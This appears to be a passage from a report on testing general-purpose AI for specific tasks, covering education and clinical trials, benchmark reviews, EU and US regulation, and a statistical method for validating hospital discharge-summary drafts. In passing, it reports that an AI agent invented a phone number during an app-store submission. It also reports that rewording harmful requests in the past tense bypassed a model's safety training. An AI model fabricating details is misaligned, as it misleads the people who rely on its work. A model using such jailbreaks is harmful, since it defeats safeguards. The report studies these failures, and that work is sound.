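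The three larger trials differed in the product, the students' age and ability, the teacher's role, what the tutor was compared with and how success was measured. The teacher's role is the most convincing explanation for the contrast between Sierra Leone and Tennessee, because records show that students in Sierra Leone used the tutor much more. But no trial gave Gemini to students in Tennessee or put Khanmigo into teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone, so nobody knows how much each difference contributed.

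### Other settings and newer models

A randomised trial is the best available way to find out whether adding a product to one particular workflow changed the results there. A school in Ohio with well-qualified teachers and a laptop for every child cannot assume that it would gain 0.26 SD from Gemini, and a university with weak student support need not expect to lose 0.37 SD. The result will carry over better to buyers whose users, staff and existing alternatives are more like those in the trial.

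Models also become outdated before trials of them finish. GPT-4o was already a year old when the second Penda trial began, and far better models were available by the time the results appeared, so Agweyu and colleagues treat their findings as a record of one point in time. In Sierra Leone, the model changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro during the trial, and the report gives one combined result. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start helping without waiting for a student to ask.

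A trial's details can still suggest what a better model would change. Experts approved of 92% of Penda's red alerts, so a model that got all of them right would improve only a small share of the advice. Persuading clinicians to act on the advice would probably matter more. Similarly, a better tutor in Tennessee would have made little difference to students who did not write to it. A new model could also make things worse, for instance by raising so many alerts that clinicians stop reading them.

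Most trials are too small to detect rare harms. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions in the second Penda trial to AI Consult. But with 4,693 patients, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about one in 1,560. At that rate, more than 250 people would be harmed each year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, for whom bad advice could be most dangerous. Harms that rare may appear only once a product is in wide use, which is one reason to release it in stages.

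## What developers and deployers test, and what the law requires

Penda Health studied AI Consult with staff and patients in its own clinics. Most published tests of general-purpose models resemble actual use much less closely, though companies also run tests they never publish.

### Reviews of published tests

Weidinger and colleagues wrote that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with a system, and fewer than 10% considered its wider context. The figures come from *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), for which Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. They searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' technical documents, and asked other researchers for any evaluations they had missed.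 They sorted the evaluations by whether each examined a model's output alone, people using the system, or its effects on society.

The collection covers safety evaluations on subjects such as bias, misinformation and malicious use, so the percentages do not show how many tests of legal research, for example, involved lawyers. Each evaluation counts once, no matter how many teams ran it. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate nearly all the audits and user trials from 2024 onwards.

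Rauh and colleagues also describe how developers can use a narrow test to measure something broader. Researchers built two sets of sentences, Winogender and WinoBias, to study how programs work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later used these sentences to measure social bias in general, because the results show whether a model associates certain jobs with men or women. Of the 95 evaluations of toxic or unfair representation in the collection, 23% measured bias through links between gender and occupation. A model could do well on those and still treat people unfairly because of their age, religion or disability.

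Medicine has had more testing than most fields, but little of it has used real patients' records. A systematic review in the journal *JAMA* covered 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as exam questions and invented cases. Of all 519 studies, 95.4% measured accuracy, while 4.6% considered practical matters of deployment and 1.2% checked whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right.

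Researchers did not always test the tasks that hospitals were adopting. Tests of medical knowledge made up 44.5% of the studies. Only four studies looked at writing clinical notes, although several American health systems had already introduced software for this. The reviewers sorted studies by title and abstract with help from GPT-4, so they may have missed some that mentioned patient data only in the full paper, but these are unlikely to raise the share using patient data much above 5%.

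*Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* found that medical professionals judged the answers in 56.3% of 142 studies, while 37.3% used test questions. Expert judgement can catch dangerous advice that an answer key would miss, but it still does not show what a patient does with the advice. Ferreira and Rosa, in *Large language models in healthcare* (September 2026), still described standard evaluation methods as inconsistently applied.

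In the largest review of benchmarks, which covers many fields, Bean and colleagues filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences with a keyword search and an AI model, then had 29 specialists read the remaining papers. They kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Fewer than 10% of these benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-English request into a working database query. About 41% used at least some invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe.

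An invented task can still be useful, because it can isolate an ability that real work mixes with others. The weak statistics are harder to excuse, since only 16% of the papers gave margins of error or used statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the rest cannot tell whether a small lead is luck. Just over half of all the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who independently coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

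### What developers announce and what else they test

Buyers are more likely to see a product announcement than a conference paper. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Buyers cannot use those to compare models from different developers unless someone else runs the tests. The most popular benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half the announcements.

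Labels for the same benchmark also varied between announcements. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI once used it to illustrate "cost-efficient intelligence". About three-quarters of all announcements cited at least one of five popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. One of the five, GPQA Diamond, consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology questions, so a law firm can learn very little from it about legal research.

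Developers continued to cite benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark. More than 60% of that benchmark's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after the report.

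Baack and colleagues also found that developers increasingly cited tests in which a model plans a series of steps or operates other software, and that some began to cite health benchmarks. This is an improvement, because such tests are closer to paid work than exam questions are. The study covers only what companies chose to advertise in announcements. It leaves out private tests and model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases.

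Those other tests can be extensive, but many are designed to find dangers rather than ordinary mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of which concentrate on severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A review of ten audits that AI companies carried out on their own models found that the audits mostly examined hypothetical users trying to misuse a model and lacked realistic cases from education, creative work and public policy. A developer can therefore spend heavily on testing without measuring how often its model makes ordinary mistakes, such as giving a voter the wrong deadline.

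More spending would not remove the evaluation gap, the difference between test results and behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they name, for instance because a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Second, even accurate scores may not predict what happens with real users. Third, nobody can anticipate every failure. In one experiment, rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training.

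In another experiment, researchers further trained language models to sound warmer. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to the originals'. A company that changed its chatbot's tone and then reran the usual benchmarks could easily have missed the increase in errors.

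### What deployers test

A hospital can partly make up for missing tests by running its own. Using a national survey, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023, for example to estimate which patients might deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals that built their own models or had healthier finances were more likely to test.

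These were mostly specialised tools, such as Epic's sepsis model, yet about two in five of the hospitals that used them reported no local test of accuracy. The survey relied on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that had briefly checked one model might have given the same answer as one that had thoroughly checked many models.

Comparable figures for law firms and election offices are hard to find. Hardy and colleagues interviewed practitioners from several industries and counted 35 remarks about areas that needed more benchmarks and 14 about areas that had enough. Eight remarks concerned uses that had no relevant benchmark. This suggests that some deployers look for a suitable test and fail to find one.

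### Whether generality is to blame

Raji's work implies that claims of generality lead to weak testing. These reviews show that testing is often weak, but not that such claims are the cause. To show that, researchers would need to compare products offered for many uses with products offered for one, which none of these reviews does. They might go through the files of several hundred hospitals and record how each AI product was sold and whether the hospital tested it locally. They would then have to allow for the product's price, its risks and the hospital's budget.

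Existing evidence gives some reason to doubt that generality is the main cause. Rauh and colleagues note that researchers had already found similar gaps across machine learning, where people commonly assume they can evaluate a system apart from its surroundings. They also observe that AI specialists know automated benchmarks well and prefer them to social science methods. That preference would produce narrow tests of specialised models too.

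Cost is another possible cause. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad collection of tests, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. Researchers could run GLUE on a laptop in a few hours. A deployer with a single task could run a model on 500 triage cases for $20, at the four cents per patient that Penda paid. But if three doctors each spent five minutes deciding the right answer to every case, they would need 125 hours in total.

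Companies also face pressure to release quickly. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while other people bear much of the harm from a faulty product. Outsiders have time to test, but they often do not know what data a company used for training or what its internal tests found, so they cannot tell whether a good score came partly from memorized test material.

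Generality probably still makes the testing problem worse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot test every use of a model that people apply in medicine, finance and education. This would be true even if companies stopped boasting about general intelligence, and it gives them a reason to leave the testing to their customers. How much this adds to the effects of habit, cost, haste and secrecy is unknown.

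### European law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The company must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. These duties have applied since August 2025.

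The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks, and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms that arise from the most advanced capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe a 2025 code of practice that explains how companies can comply. A provider could follow this code without measuring, for example, how many patients its model under-triages.

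The rules for high-risk systems come much closer to requiring such a measurement, because they are based on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Before selling the system, the provider must test it using measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to that purpose. The provider must also state the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it.

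The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and small differences in purpose can decide the matter:

| Task | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes |
| Researching the law | Yes for a court, no for a law firm |
| Answering questions about how to vote | No, unless the system is meant to influence the result or how people vote |
| Tutoring | Yes if the system assesses what students have learned, no if it only explains |

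A listed system can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The list also omits some uses in which errors can cause harm. For example, a law firm's research tool may invent a case and cause a client to lose a lawsuit, but it does not have to pass the tests that would be required if a court used it.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that came into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, but the AI Act does not yet require anyone to test a triage system built on it.

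Other laws cover part of this interval. Europe's medical device rules already require evidence that software works if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Those rules also depend on the maker's stated purpose for the software.

### The American test of intended use

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, company statements and how the product is sold. A chatbot offered for writing letters, programming and answering general questions does not become a device just because it can answer a question about chest pain. A company that wanted to sell the same model to detect heart attacks would normally need FDA review first.

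When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That disclaimer does not settle the product's intended use, because the FDA can also consider the company's other statements. OpenAI has since advertised that its newer model is better at recognising when somebody may need urgent care. It is debatable whether that claim describes a helpful feature of a general product or a medical purpose, and the answer affects whether anyone outside the company must see evidence before release.

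Some software for professionals has its own exemption under a 2016 law. A program that gives a clinician recommendations does not count as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the reasons for them and the program meets certain other conditions, such as not analysing medical images. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against some programs that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A tool like AI Consult might qualify, depending on how well it explained its advice.

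This exemption does not cover software for patients, but an older FDA policy often has a similar effect. The policy lists types of medical app that the agency could regulate but generally chooses not to. One type takes users through questions about their symptoms and recommends the kind of medical facility they need. A company may therefore be able to sell a simple triage questionnaire without FDA review. The agency had fixed checklists in mind, and it is unclear how far the policy extends to a chatbot that writes its own questions and advice.

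Outside medicine, more of the duty falls on the people who use AI. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, lawyers must understand a tool's limits and check its output, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A White House memorandum of April 2025 told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and gave them a year to comply, but it does not bind county election offices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes voluntary agreements in the United States and Britain under which major companies let government institutes evaluate their models.

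### Uses that fall between provider and deployer

Google DeepMind (2023) proposed dividing safety testing by what each party knows. The company that develops a model would be mainly responsible for testing its capabilities. Businesses that build applications would mainly test how people interact with them, and outside groups would mainly study the effects on society. This division makes sense when somebody has built an application for a known group of users.

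Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, divide the work in much the same way. They doubt that providers can ensure fairness for uses they cannot foresee, so they ask providers to study how their design choices affect later users and to disclose whom they supply. They want deployers, who are closer to those users, to test rigorously in context. The paper is about fairness, but providers have the same difficulty with accuracy. A provider can measure how often a model misreads a symptom in general, but not how often a particular hospital's patients will fail to mention that symptom.

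Raman and colleagues explain that, under European law, a deployer may also take on a provider's duties if it substantially changes a general-purpose system or gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose. Once the postponed rules apply, a hospital that turns a general chatbot into a triage service will have to test it as if the hospital had built it.

The hospital may find this difficult. The original provider normally has to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the hospital would be responsible for a system whose training and internal test results it could not examine. Such warnings do not always stop people, as Nabla's use of Whisper for medical notes shows.

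A use can also begin without anyone deciding on it. Suppose a small clinic subscribes to a chatbot, sold as a writing assistant, to draft letters. After some months a receptionist starts pasting in patients' messages and asking which ones are urgent. Nobody has written down that the product now does triage, so nobody has decided how often it may underrate a message's urgency or tested how often it does. In Europe the clinic may have taken on a provider's duties without noticing. If a patient came to harm, it might also be hard to say who was liable. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains uncertain how existing law applies when developers, application builders, deployers and users all contributed to a harm.

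When someone at home asks a chatbot about their own chest pain, there is no deployer under the AI Act, because the Act's definition excludes personal use. No hospital has chosen the product for that person or checked it on similar patients. Outsiders can audit the product, as the Mount Sinai team did, but only the provider can test it before it reaches the public. Whether the law requires the provider to do so depends largely on what the provider says the product is for.

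## How to validate a system for one task before deployment

A hospital can test a general-purpose model before any patient depends on it, whatever the provider says the product is for. Suppose a hospital wants to save time by having a model draft discharge summaries, which take 15 to 30 minutes each to write (Stanford University, 2026). These summaries tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines changed and what still needs doing.

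The hospital can't judge from published results whether a model is good enough. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies. Only two tested a model on data from institutions or populations not involved in its development, and only one analysed the risk to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap in how AI products reach clinics.

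### The use and its limits

The hospital first writes down what the system will do. For example, it will draft the account of the hospital stay for adults discharged from the medical wards within 30 days of admission, using only the notes in their records. A doctor who treated the patient will check, correct and sign every draft. The system will not change the medicines list or write to patients.

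A system's practical limits determine what needs testing. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* that some patients' notes at a London hospital were too long for GPT-4 to read at once. They added a step that split the notes into five overlapping pieces and removed repetition. That step could lose a fact, so a hospital that admits long-stay patients has to test it. The provider's default content filter also blocked some clinical notes because it classified their language as violent, and the hospital had to change the setting. Running a benchmark on the model alone would not have revealed either problem.

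Critics of this kind of testing point out that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The hospital can prevent many unforeseen uses by making the tool available only from the discharge screen on the listed wards, with no box for free questions. Staff may still copy a draft into other documents. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a study at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, warns that small inaccuracies can persist and build up when staff reuse summaries. The objection remains strong for a public chatbot, because limits tight enough to make the chatbot testable would remove most of its usefulness.

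### Errors and pass marks

Next, the hospital groups possible errors by how much harm they could do and sets a pass mark for each level before it sees any results. The marks below are only illustrations.

| Severity | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious: could kill or permanently harm | Omits that doctors stopped a blood thinner after a bleed | 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% of drafts |
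| Moderate: could delay treatment | Omits a follow-up scan | No more than 5 percentage points above doctors' own summaries |
| Minor: wastes the reader's time | Repeats a normal test result | No more than 15% of drafts |

Whether a 1% limit on seriously wrong drafts is strict enough depends on the number of patients. The university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, discharged 1,065 people in one week of April 2025. At that volume, a 1% rate would mean about ten such drafts a week, which is tolerable only if doctors catch nearly all of them.

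Each criterion needs its own score because a total can hide the errors that matter. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 summaries by Groningen's doctors with 292 by GPT-4o for the same patients. Clinicians scored each summary for completeness, correctness and conciseness without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written it. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both kinds, well within the two-point difference that the researchers had agreed in advance to treat as equivalent. But the model's summaries were less complete and more concise, and these differences cancelled out in the total. Both reviewers distrusted nine of the model's summaries and none of the doctors'.

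An error count does not show how serious the errors are. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, sorted 19 hallucinations by whether they could affect diagnosis or treatment. Ten could, including five of the six outright fabrications.

### How many cases

If a fraction p of drafts contain a serious error, the chance that n independent drafts are all free of one is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

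(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. With no serious error in 300 cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Every error raises the bound and the number of cases needed to get back under 1%:

| Serious errors found | Upper bound, if found in 300 cases | Cases needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 630 |
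| 3 | 2.6% | about 775 |

The rule also helps when reading other people's results. When Stanford piloted a drafting tool in 2025, its doctors saw no potential for severe harm in the 100 summaries they rated. Even if those 100 were a fair sample, the true rate of summaries with that potential could be as high as 3%. Carenzo and colleagues kept nine cases for their final test and asked doctors whether they would sign each draft. The doctors refused one, so the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

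The cases also have to be independent, unlike the repeated vignettes in the ChatGPT Health audit. The urgent-care journal JUCM describes a study that compared emergency discharge notes, 300 of each kind, but six doctors had produced them for the same 50 patients.

A strict pass mark also fails many good systems. A system with a true serious error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without a serious error. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. If a promising system fails, the hospital may want to adjust the instructions and try again, but repeated attempts weaken the test. A system with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt and about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five, even with new cases each time. The hospital should decide beforehand how many attempts to allow, and use more cases if it allows several.

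If checking a draft against the record takes as long as writing a summary, doctors will need 75 to 150 hours to check 300 cases. Checking without the record would save time, but a wrong dose can look plausible to somebody who can't look up the right one. The reviewers in Groningen didn't use the record, so their report of no hallucinations is weak evidence that there were none.

Whether the time spent on validation is reasonable depends on the hospital's size. If the tool saved one minute per summary, Groningen would recover the 150 hours in under nine weeks. A hospital with 50 discharges a week would need about three and a half years, so the objection that validation takes too much time is serious for small hospitals. Weidinger and colleagues suggest concentrating effort on the riskiest uses, such as those in medicine and law. A tool that drafts minutes of staff meetings could reasonably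 go into use after a few dozen checks. Discharge summaries are too risky for that, so a small hospital will have to use evidence from elsewhere.

### Which cases

Most of the test cases should be a random sample of the hospital's recent discharges. Published studies often choose cases differently. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco, drew 100 cases at random, but only from stays of three to six days. In London, doctors hand-picked 52 of their own patients for variety, which helps find faults but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. In Groningen, only 300 of the 1,065 patients had a finished letter to compare, and the researchers could not check whether those 300 resembled the rest. The researchers also left out six cases in which the system failed to produce a summary. A hospital should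 count such cases as failures, since a doctor would have to write those summaries by hand.

A random sample contains few rare cases. If 2% of patients go home with a new blood thinner, 300 random cases will include about six of them. The hospital can add 100 more and then weight each group by its share of discharges:

overall error rate = Σ (group's share of discharges × group's error rate)

Suppose a system makes serious errors for 15% of patients taking a new blood thinner, who make up 2% of all patients, and for 1% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 15%, or about 1.3%. A test that pooled 300 ordinary cases with 100 blood-thinner cases would instead give 4.5%, because blood-thinner patients are a much larger share of the test than of the patient population. The 15% rate matters most, because it would justify excluding those patients from the tool even if the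 overall rate were acceptable.

### What general scores can add

Broad benchmark scores are relevant evidence, because the general factor makes a model that does well elsewhere more likely to do well here. The hospital can include them by treating them as a prior, an estimate made before the local test and worth a stated number of cases. Suppose broad scores suggest that 95% of drafts will be acceptable, and the hospital treats this as worth 20 cases. It then tests 100 local cases and finds 85 acceptable:

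(20 × 0.95 + 85) / (20 + 100) = 104 / 120 = 86.7%

The weight matters a great deal:

| Weight of the prior, in cases | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% |
| 20 | 86.7% |
| 100 | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 94.1% |

A benchmark with 1,000 questions does not deserve a weight of 1,000, because those questions were not discharge summaries from this hospital. The right weight depends on how well broad scores have predicted local results in the past. If the prior rate is r and such predictions typically miss the true local rate by s, the weight is roughly:

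r × (1 − r) / s² − 1

If r is 0.95 and the typical miss is 5 percentage points, the weight is 18 cases, close to the 20 in the example. If the typical miss is 7 points, the weight drops to about 9 cases.

Few hospitals have enough past tests to calculate s. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* addresses the similar problem of how much a model's results in other subjects should influence its estimated ability in one. Borrowing from other subjects makes the estimate less noisy but biases it if the subjects differ. The paper sets the amount of borrowing by cross-validation, hiding some of the answers and choosing the amount that best predicts them. In its simulations, merging the subjects completely worked well when they were very similar and badly when they were not. A hospital with results from several departments could use the same method. A hospital without such results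 can try several weights and collect more local cases if the choice of weight changes its decision.

With a pass mark of 86%, for example, the system above would fail on the local evidence alone and pass only because of the prior. The two sources also differ too much for the hospital to average them. If the true rate were 95%, a score of 85 out of 100 or lower would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The hospital should find out why its cases are harder. For serious errors it should leave the prior out, because a broad average gives almost no information about how often a model omits a stopped medicine.

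The best answer to the cost objection is that hospitals can share results, which can deserve more weight than any benchmark. A small hospital might combine a neighbour's 300 cases with 50 of its own, if the two use the same product and keep similar records. It would need to know how the neighbour ran the test, but evaluation reports seldom give such detail. The reports that Staufer and colleagues scored averaged only 0.15 out of 2 for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Sharing also only partly answers the objection, because 50 local cases with no serious errors can only rule out a serious error rate above about 6%.

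### Comparison with present practice

A new system can be an improvement without being perfect. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that conventional reports are often incomplete, late or missing a workable plan for the patient's care at home. The hospital should therefore have reviewers mark its doctors' own summaries in the same way as the system's drafts, without knowing which is which.

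The California study shows why the doctors' summaries need marking as well as the model's. Reviewers liked the two kinds equally, but the model's summaries averaged 2.9 distinct errors and the doctors' averaged 1.8. Potential harm was low for both, though higher for the model's. A hospital that counted only the model's errors might have rejected the model for faults that doctors often commit too. If it had asked only which version readers preferred, it would have missed the difference in errors.

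Showing that a system is no worse than doctors can take more cases than showing that serious errors are rare. If 10% of the system's drafts and 10% of doctors' summaries contain a moderate error, the hospital needs about 450 of each for an 80% chance of showing that the drafts' error rate is at most 5 percentage points higher. Comparing a draft with a doctor's summary of the same patient can reduce that number. If the rate of serious errors is 2% for both and the permitted difference is 1 point, the hospital would need about 2,400 of each, which is more than most hospitals can manage.

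### The system and its users together

A draft depends on both the model and the software that finds the right record, collects the notes, puts them in order and returns the text to the right screen. If a process has 20 independent steps and each works 99% of the time, all 20 work about 82% of the time (0.99^20). For the whole process to reach 99%, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. Real steps are rarely independent, and a later one may catch an earlier mistake, so the hospital should test the whole process rather than multiply estimates for its parts.

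Validation needs to examine how a system completes a task as well as whether it finishes. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, but the researchers found from its logs that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review process. A single success also shows only that a system can do a task, so one excellent summary in a sales demonstration doesn't establish that the system is reliable.

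The doctor who signs the draft is part of the system too. In the emergency-note comparison, notes that doctors wrote with the model's help scored better than notes they wrote alone, and the median time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. But graders rated the unedited drafts slightly higher still:

| Average score out of 5 | Doctor alone | Doctor with model | Unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.23 | 4.34 |
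| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.38 | 4.45 |

Given these average scores, a hospital can't assume that human review only improves a draft. But the differences are small, and the averages don't show whether the doctors removed the few dangerous errors.

To measure what share of errors doctors catch in review, the hospital could plant known errors in drafts about past patients and ask doctors to correct them. If 2% of real drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch 80% of such errors, 0.4% of signed summaries will still contain one. If the 80% came from doctors catching 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. The test would probably also overestimate this rate, because people who know they are being tested read more carefully than they do at the end of a night shift.

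### A silent run

Before doctors use the drafts, the hospital can run the system on live cases without showing its output to anyone involved in treatment. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this kind of silent trial as testing in the intended setting without affecting patients or the hospital's work. The system drafts a summary for every eligible discharge while doctors write theirs as usual, and reviewers later compare a random sample of the pairs.

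A silent run on live cases can reveal faults that tests on a tidy set of old cases miss. For example, a laboratory result may arrive after the system has read the record, or a ward may keep its notes in an unexpected place. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that used a silent run to choose settings for an X-ray system and prepare the safety documents for its introduction. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent runs partly because randomised trials are expensive, so obvious faults are best found beforehand.

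The hospital should ask for details if a seller says a product has passed a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure. A silent trial also can't show how doctors will treat the drafts, since they never see any.

### Release in stages

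A cautious release might start with volunteers on one ward, with a second doctor checking every signed summary. The hospital could then turn on the tool for a randomly chosen half of its doctors. NYU Langone, a New York health system, plans a trial of this kind to measure note quality and time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Before the release begins, the hospital should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage and for stopping. It also needs a backup plan in case the tool fails, which may mean ensuring that new doctors still learn to write summaries themselves.

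The strongest objection to this caution is that delay can do harm. Suppose serious errors appear in 3% of the summaries doctors write alone and 2% of those they write with the tool. At Groningen's volume, each week of delay would mean about ten or eleven avoidable serious errors. Doctors would also lose other benefits, possibly including lower burnout. In Stanford's pilot, average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the pilot was small and had no comparison group.

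Before the test, however, the hospital does not know whether the tool lowers the error rate or raises it. If the two error rates were swapped, releasing the tool early would cause as many errors as it would otherwise have prevented. Releasing it in stages limits the loss in either case, because some patients benefit early if the tool is good and few are harmed if it is bad. Delay is hardest to defend when current practice is very poor, mistakes are easy to reverse and further testing is unlikely to change the decision. A hospital whose summaries regularly arrive weeks late might sensibly start supervised use on a first ward much sooner.

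### Monitoring

Once the tool is in use, voluntary feedback will be skewed. Stanford's doctors gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use. They may have rejected some of those 165 because they were bad, in which case the feedback makes the tool look safer than it was.

A monthly random sample avoids this problem, but the hospital must decide in advance what result will trigger action. Suppose it checks 50 summaries a month and investigates whenever two or more contain a serious error. If the true rate stays at 1%, about 9% of months will produce a false alarm. If the rate rises to 3%, the check has a 44% chance of detecting the rise in any one month and about an 83% chance within three. A larger sample would distinguish the two rates more reliably but take more work to check. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews,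 finds that experts widely recommend monitoring but seldom specify which measures to use or what level should trigger action. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

Software can automatically record doctors' edits as an additional signal, but not every edit corrects an error. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) sorts edits into types, using records of 30,000 patient encounters from a product that drafts clinical notes. A doctor may correct a mistake, change the style or add something that was not in the notes. According to the paper, training a model to reproduce edited summaries from the notes alone could teach it to make up plausible laboratory results. A fall in edits may mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them closely.

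Other models can do some of the checking. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* found that a panel of models could check facts in summaries about as reliably as experts, which would make frequent testing much cheaper. The Guy's and St Thomas' study considers cases in which the judging model is less accurate than the model that wrote the summary. To guard against this, a hospital can have doctors re-mark some of the judging model's decisions each month, including some where it passed the summary.

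### Lessons from drugs, cars and aircraft

Weidinger and colleagues point out that drug companies already test in stages before a product reaches vulnerable patients, and that doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects afterwards. An American database of such reports helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials then issued a warning and changed the dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Reports about medical devices also revealed failures linked to race, which led to new guidance on who should take part in device trials. A hospital can do the same on a small scale by adding each serious error it finds while using a system to that system's test cases.

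The list of errors may need to change, as it did in car safety. Early efforts focused on bad drivers, through education, licences and laws against drink-driving. Regulators later turned to seat belts and protecting passengers in a crash, and European rules eventually covered pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, a hospital may start by counting wrong facts and later discover that family doctors misread summaries that are entirely correct.

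A silent run is meant to find faults before deployment, much as aircraft makers use simulations to find faults before anyone flies. The analogy is limited because nobody can model how a tired doctor edits a draft with equations as good as those engineers have for airflow over a wing.

These industries also have institutions that no single hospital can replace. Since the 1960s the United States has had a road safety agency that sets standards, monitors vehicles and can have faulty ones recalled. Weidinger and colleagues cite its estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, though much of that is due to better car design as well as testing. Discharge-summary tools may have no equivalent regulator. The Groningen researchers classed theirs as documentation support, which put it outside Europe's medical device rules.

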